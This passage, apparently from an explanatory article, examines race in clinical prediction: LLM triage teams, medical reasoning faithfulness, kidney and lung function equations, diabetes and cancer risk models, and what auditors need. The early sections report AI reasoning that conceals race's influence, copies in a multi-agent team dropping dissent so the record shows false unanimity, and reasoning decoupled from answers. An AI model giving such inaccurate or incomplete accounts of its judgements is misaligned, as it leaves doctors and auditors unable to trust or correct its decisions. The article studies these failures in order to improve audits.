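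Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the gap by deleting the patient's race from the case description used at the final step. No gap moved by more than about 0.02, and some grew. The final step still received the team's triage levels, test orders and admission decisions, which race had already affected. Telling every copy to set aside stereotypes made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

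Deleting race before any copy saw the case did work, because it made the two versions identical. This is easy when only a single word indicates race, but a real record would still contain proxies for race.

When the researchers had two of the models explain their judgements, the final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 comparisons. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those 62 mentioned race. Some of the differences were presumably random, so their explanations had no reason to mention it. But a reviewer who read all 1,983 would have found no sign that race had affected the others.

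The decisions themselves would not have looked wrong either. If one version of a patient got level 2 and the other got level 3, a doctor could defend either level for many patients. The models working alone matched the real triage level only 35–44% of the time, so an error of one level was common, and they were about equally accurate for both versions. Discussion also removed signs of doubt. In one case, three of the five copies initially rated the Black version one level more urgent than the White version, and the other two rated both versions the same. After one round of discussion, those two had changed their rating of the Black version to match the majority, and the record showed a unanimous team.

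A hospital's reviewers would see only one version of each patient's case. The triage level could be plausible, the medical reason sensible and the team in agreement, and all three could be sound when judged on their own terms. The fault shows up only when somebody changes the patient's race, runs the case again and compares the results. Wang and colleagues therefore want auditors to put both versions through the whole system.

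### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

If the written reasoning does not determine the answer, its silence about race is weaker evidence still. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on medical exam questions. They made edits that the reasoning ought to reflect, such as negating a symptom, changing "mild" to "severe", or swapping the patient's age or sex. They did not change race. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, they measured

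$$\text{Decoupling rate} = \Pr[\text{reasoning ignores the edit and the answer stays the same}]$$

The average was 72.9%. In one example, a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to one about the chronic form, but Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

An unchanged answer was often reasonable, because two doctors judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they checked. It is more worrying that the reasoning did not reflect the edit. Xu and colleagues also found that damaging the reasoning partway through, or not asking for any, did not generally make the answers less accurate. Most of the models were small or a few years old, and multiple-choice questions may need little reasoning, so newer models working on hard cases could depend on it more. Results also varied between models trained to reason at length,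 with a rate of 51% for one and 80% for another.

The reasoning can also change when the answer does not. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, changed only the patient's pronouns and found that GPT-4.1's reasoning shifted in some cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or willingness to take medicine when given the patient's background. These assumptions could influence a doctor who reads the explanation, even if the diagnosis stays the same for everyone in a swap test.

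### How far the results apply

The clinical effects of race in these studies are mostly small. The largest gap in *Disparity Laundering* is 0.069 triage levels, or about seven one-level changes per 100 patients. Wang and colleagues did not test the gaps for statistical significance and relied instead on their consistent direction. The 20 combinations share the same 120 cases and five models, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent results would.

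The findings of Wang and colleagues conflict less with those of Young and Matthews than the studies' conclusions suggest. In the pain study, the average rating was slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients in 15 of 17 model settings when the prompt stated race, although the median difference was only 0.03 points out of 10. Both studies therefore found a small difference in the same direction. Young and Matthews required each difference to be statistically significant on its own, while Wang and colleagues counted how often a difference in that direction appeared.

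Other experiments found effects in different directions. Language models recommended fewer tests for low-income patients, and a model rated Black patients as more likely to become belligerent when Ahsan and Wallace strengthened its race-linked feature. A hospital therefore needs to test a model on the decision it will be used for.

Most of the tests also use artificial labels. Few of the discharge summaries in Ahsan and Wallace's data stated the patient's race, so a prompt that opens with "a 47-year-old Black male" differs from what a model would usually read. An explicit label might make a model more cautious about race than a subtler sign would. Young and Matthews tested names for this reason and still found no difference that remained significant after correction, but they did not test dialect, insurance status or the tone of a doctor's notes.

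It is hard to say how the strongest current models would behave. The teams in *Disparity Laundering* used open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 dates from 2024. The pain study included an open model released in October 2026, but its models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were smaller or older. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger commercial model, GPT-5, on 500 emergency cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ groups, while GPT-4o did so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. Newer models are therefore not necessarily less biased, but a hospital cannot assume that a result for GPT-5 holds for the model it is buying.

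### When the reasoning does mention race

Some models often mention demographic information. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background as a strength in admissions, while in lending it noted the background and called it irrelevant. Calling the background irrelevant does not prove that it had no effect, which only a swap test could check.

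A demographic reason can also be medically appropriate. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a patient's African descent as one reason to suspect a particular kidney disease. The diagnosis and reasoning were clinically appropriate, but the answer lost points on an automated bias score for mentioning descent. Training a model to do well on such a score would reward it for leaving race out of its stated reasoning, whether or not race still affected its answers.

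## When is reliance on a demographic feature a fault?

Only some reliance on race is a fault, but an automated score that penalises every mention of descent counts all of it as one. An explanation of the model cannot show which reliance is a fault, because that depends on facts about the patients.

The invented hospital's model flags borderline patients only if they are in group 1, although half of the borderline patients in each group need care. In a second invented hospital with the same model, all 100 borderline patients in group 1 need care and none in group 0 do. Perhaps group 1 lives near a factory whose fumes make a borderline result more serious, and the hospital has no record of this. The model makes no mistakes in the second hospital, but its scores, SHAP values and demographic swap test result are the same in both.

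Even an audit may not distinguish the two. If doctors at the first hospital never diagnosed the 50 borderline patients in group 0 who were ill, the records would show no missed patients in either group.

### Kidney function and the argument for removal

Many doctors want race out of clinical tools altogether. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician calls race a sociopolitical construct with no scientific basis. The physician welcomes the race-free PREVENT equations for heart risk, which became the rule in March 2026. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a review by a US health policy organisation, reports that more and more specialties and institutions are turning away from tools that take race into account.

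The best-known change concerns the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. Black Americans have higher creatinine on average, and the developers of older equations assumed that this came from greater muscle mass. According to the review *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the equations therefore raised Black patients' estimates by about 16%, which delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants.

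Suppose a patient's creatinine, age and sex give an estimated kidney filtration rate of 18. If the laboratory has recorded her as Black, the estimate becomes 18 × 1.16 = 20.9. In the United States, patients can generally start building up time on the transplant waiting list at 20 or below, so the adjustment alone would delay her start. A demographic swap test would reveal this effect, but not whether her kidneys actually filter at 18 or at 21.

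To find that out, researchers have to measure GFR directly and compare. One common measure of accuracy is

$$P_{30} = \Pr\left[\,|\text{eGFR} - \text{GFR}| \le 0.30 \times \text{GFR}\,\right]$$

which is the share of patients whose estimate falls within 30% of the measured value. As *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts, a joint task force of two US kidney organisations spent ten months on the question from July 2020. It weighed accuracy alongside five other considerations, including the consequences for care, and recommended that all US laboratories adopt a new equation without race.

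Researchers disagreed about how much removing race from the equation reduced its accuracy. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review, reports that Inker and colleagues refitted the equation without race and found similar agreement with measured stages of kidney disease, with modest bias remaining. Hsu and colleagues found larger bias and poorer accuracy. Chi-yuan Hsu, a kidney specialist in San Francisco, told Popular Science, "I personally wanted race out of the equation", but he expected harms as well as benefits. An estimate that is too low can also hurt a patient, for instance if her doctor cuts the dose of a drug she needs.

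Better measurement may remove the need to choose. Both research teams found that equations based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were accurate without race. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* adds that race-free equations using both cystatin C and creatinine were more accurate and left smaller differences between Black and other patients.

Most US laboratories and hospitals have dropped the race-based calculation, according to the American Kidney Fund's *eGFR Test Change*. But *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes uneven adoption across health systems, and in June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a switch to race-free estimates for decisions about medication.

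### Lung function and the meaning of "normal"

Spirometry, the standard breathing test, measures how much air a patient can blow out in one second (FEV₁). Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For many years they also matched on race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* applied three versions of the expected value to the same Americans. "Impaired" in the table means below the lower limit of normal.

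| Reference equation | Expected FEV₁, Black participants | Black participants impaired | White participants impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| For white people | 3.5 litres | 36.9% | 8.5% |
| For other or mixed groups | 3.2 litres | 21.3% | 5.1% |
| For Black people | 3.0 litres | 9.3% | 2.4% |

A Black patient who blows out 2.6 litres has 74% of the expected value under the first equation and 87% under the last. Doctors often treat 80% as the bottom of the normal range, so whether her result counts as normal depends on which equation they use.

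The objection to the race-specific equation is that it may treat lung damage as normal. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* argues that race is a poor proxy for the more likely causes of lower lung function, such as childhood pollution and poor nutrition. If those causes have harmed many people in a group, the group's average lung function reflects that harm. *Race-specific spirometry equations may overestimate asthma control in Black children and adolescents* cites several studies in which differences in body proportions did not explain the racial gap.

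Mortality data provide an independent check on the equations. If lower readings were harmless in Black patients, a low reading should be less dangerous for them than for white patients. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* summarises evidence that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race, and that adjusting for race does not improve the prediction of clinical events. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in April 2023. The case for removing race seems stronger for spirometry than for the creatinine equation used to assess kidney function, where removing it may reduce accuracy, because it apparently does not do so in spirometry.

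The new equations change many diagnoses. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the number of Black patients with restriction, a pattern that suggests small or stiff lungs, rose by nearly 40%. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* studied patients at a safety-net hospital and found fewer normal results among Black patients and more among white and Hispanic patients.

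A diagnosis may or may not help a patient, depending on its consequences. Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) reported national estimates that the race-neutral equations would disqualify another 754,000 Black people from firefighting jobs. They would also raise disability payments to Black veterans by $1.1 billion a year and lower payments to White veterans by $524 million. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group that now uses the race-neutral equations, describes a 2025 article that calls for a remedy for people whose compensation the old equations may have reduced.

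### When removing race makes predictions worse

In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski defends using race to predict disease. He argues that, for a patient, race is one more piece of information that may help. He accepts that race could become irrelevant if doctors knew enough about the patient's DNA and environment. Some patients may find the use of race offensive, but he knew of no research on how many do.

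Some of the best evidence for this view comes from diabetes screening. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on about 18,000 US adults. Among Asian patients given a 1% risk by a model that used only age and body mass index, about 2% had diabetes. Among White patients given a 2% risk, just under 1.5% had it. Doctors recommend screening above a risk of about 1.5%, so some Asian patients who should have been screened would have been missed if doctors had followed the model. Adding other inputs, such as family history, income and insurance, did not fix the problem.

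A model can also use race to correct for bad data. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of the cancer than White participants, yet fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more said they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants and made no detectable difference for Black participants. A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it treats the lack of a reported history as equally reassuring in both groups.

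When Zink and colleagues let the model use race, Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, compared with 69.1% of the whole sample. The model's ability to rank patients barely changed. A SHAP value for race in this model would partly reflect how incomplete Black participants' family histories were and might shrink with better histories, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for evidence of a biological difference. The problem is probably common, since *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found differences by race, sex and language in the family histories of 522,105 primary care patients.

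### A cancer model with mixed results

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, used records for 4,230 patients in southern California to predict whether colorectal cancer would return within three years of surgery. One model left out race, and another included it and let its effect vary with cancer stage. The table compares the models at a risk threshold of 5%, above which a patient would get closer monitoring. Each cell gives the figure without race, then with race.

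| Group | Recurrences the model flagged | False alarms among patients without recurrence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.9% → 92.1% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 91.7% → 93.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 88.0% → 90.8% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 90.0% → 98.4% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

The model that included race caught more recurrences in all three minority groups than the model without it, but also raised more false alarms in each. Its risk estimates for Black patients also matched their outcomes better. Khor and colleagues concluded that simply omitting race may lead to worse predictions and inappropriate care for minority patients.

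*Net benefit* puts the two kinds of error on one scale:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{n} - \frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. A doctor who monitors patients at a 5% risk accepts monitoring 19 patients unnecessarily to catch one recurrence, so each false alarm counts for 1/19 of a correct flag. The table gives net benefit as a percentage of the highest value possible in each group.

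By this measure, Black patients did slightly better under the model without race. Of 1,000 Black patients, about 138 would have a recurrence. Including race would catch about two more of these recurrences but add about 85 false alarms, which cancel the benefit of 4.5 correct flags. For 1,000 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, including race would catch 10 or 11 more recurrences and add about 153 false alarms, which cancel the benefit of eight correct flags. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than using either model. These differences are small, and the study had few recurrences in each minority group, so they are weak grounds for choosing a model. They do show that which model is worse for a group can depend on which of two reasonable measures is used.

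### The path from group to outcome

Some people would settle such cases by asking why the group predicts the outcome. In the second invented hospital, it does so because pollution actually makes group 1 sicker, while in the first it does so because of doctors' failure to diagnose. The weight on *G* is the same in both, but using it in the first hospital would repeat the doctors' error with new patients.

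Manski discusses the demand that developers establish a causal link between race and illness before they use race as a predictor. The demand seems too strict for prediction alone, which needs only a correlation. But hospitals also use predictions to decide on treatment, and then the reason for the correlation matters, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. A correlation with race could mislead a hospital in the same way if one group had received better treatment in the past.

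Whether reliance on a demographic feature is a fault also depends on what the model is for. Medicare rates US dialysis centres partly by comparing their deaths with the number a model predicts. Officials stopped collecting some data on race and ethnicity in July 2025, and Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that leaving these data out could make thousands of centres look better or worse with no change in their care. If a group dies more often because centres treat it badly, including race in the model raises the number of expected deaths, so the centres are not marked down for the bad treatment. Race might still be acceptable in a forecast for one patient. The blog Healthcare Economist, summarising research on this distinction, warns that leaving race out of a model used for rewards reduces the problem without removing it.

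It is usually clearer how age and sex affect the outcome. UTICalc, the calculator for urinary infections in young children, dropped race but kept age and sex. Its sex input separates circumcised boys from girls and uncircumcised boys, a physical difference that affects how easily bacteria reach the urinary tract. The race-free kidney equations also keep age and sex, although Peng, Ang and colleagues (2022) look ahead to dropping those too in *Towards equations for estimating glomerular filtration rate without demographic characteristics*.

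Race is also harder to record consistently than date of birth. In the safety-net hospital's lung tests, patients reported their own race or a technician inferred it, and the "Black" category combined immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean with people whose families had lived in the United States for generations.

An accepted clinical role does not justify every use of age or sex. The biased model in the Michigan trial, for instance, misused age.

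### The benefit of the decisions

Another approach skips the question of causes and asks whether patients end up better off. In the diabetes study, Coots and colleagues set the cost of screening at 1 and the benefit of finding diabetes at *r* = 70. Screening a patient with risk *p* is then worth

$$U = rp - 1$$

which is above zero when *p* is more than 1/70, or about 1.4%. Take an Asian patient whose true risk is 2% and whose race-blind score is 1%. Without screening she loses 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4, or $40 if a screening costs $100.

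Few patients are in her position. Adding race left the recommendation unchanged for 84% of Asian patients, 93% of White patients and at least 96% of Hispanic and Black patients. Most patients whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where screening makes little difference. The average gain from adding race was about $7.70 for an Asian patient, $1.60 for a White patient and almost nothing for Hispanic and Black patients. Coots and colleagues conclude that the clinical gains may not justify using race if it does harm in other ways, such as lowering trust in doctors.

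The same researchers studied heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. At least 95% of people got the same recommendation whether or not the model used race. The gains from using race were much larger when there was too little treatment for everyone who could benefit, because the threshold then excludes people who would benefit substantially. If only the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease could have statins, using race would increase the net benefit per 10,000 Black patients by about 80, from a baseline of 533. These figures assume that the models with race are accurate, which favours those models.

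*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) applies a similar idea to fairness by comparing the net benefit each group gets. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, go further and follow each decision through to what happens to the patient. The *expected utility* of a decision π is

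$$EU(\pi) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid \pi)\,U(o_i)$$

where each *o* is a possible outcome, *P* is its probability and *U* is how good it is for the patient.

Anderson and colleagues applied this to UTICalc, which estimates a young child's risk of a urinary tract infection. Doctors need a urine sample to diagnose the infection, and for a child under two this usually means an uncomfortable catheter. The calculator recommends a catheter if the risk is at least 2%. The first version used race and gave Black children lower scores. The third dropped race and added the child's history of infections and the length of the fever. Anderson and colleagues drew a tree of what could follow, including the urine test, antibiotics, a resistant infection and a return visit. They based utility on the medical bill, which ranged from $900 for a simple visit to more than twice that if treatment failed, and adjusted the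 scale so that a catheter was worth it at a risk of 2%.

| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups in the share of infections flagged | 44 points | 14 points |
| Average expected utility (1 is best) | 0.9504 | 0.9499 |
| Difference in expected utility between groups | 0.015 | 0.007 |

The first row improved significantly, but the changes in the other two could be due to chance. Yet the new version changed the recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, 27 of whom would now get a catheter. It also changed the recommendation for 43 of 180 other children, 35 of whom would now avoid one. Anderson and colleagues conclude that making a model's predictions fairer does not necessarily make its outcomes fairer.

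That conclusion depends heavily on the outcome measures. A hospital bill leaves out pain and any lasting damage from an untreated infection. The probabilities come from the calculator itself, so if it understates a child's risk, it also makes her prospects without a catheter look better than they are, though correcting the probabilities made little difference. With only 292 children, the study could also have missed a real difference. The results still support dropping race from UTICalc, since this greatly narrowed the gap in detection and caused no measurable harm.

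### Evidence an auditor needs

Several responses could therefore be appropriate when a demographic feature has an attribution of 0.10, and each requires evidence from outside the model.

| What may lie behind the attribution | Evidence from outside the model | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupported assumption about the group, as in lung tests | Direct measurements, or later illness and deaths | Remove the feature |
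| A target that understates the group's need, as when a model predicts costs | A measure of health that does not depend on past care | Correct the target |
| Another input that is less reliable for the group, such as family history | Checks of that input in each group | Measure it better, and perhaps keep race until then |
| A real difference in risk that no other input captures | Outcomes by group, and the effect on decisions | Possibly no change |

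More than one row can apply to the same case. The kidney equation included a doubtful assumption about muscle, but it may have been more accurate for Black patients than its replacement, and cystatin C offered a better measurement. A hospital that removes a feature should then repeat its group audit, because proxies may keep much of the old effect. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) gives hospital leaders criteria for deciding when a model may keep race, as federal requirements narrow.

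Detection tools are still useful for finding the patients whose care could be affected. The second version of UTICalc, from 2020, kept race and added an alert for any child whose positive result depended on it, much like a built-in demographic swap test. But as Anderson and colleagues describe it, the alert covered only positive results. A Black child whose race had lowered her score to just under 2% would have received neither a catheter recommendation nor an alert.
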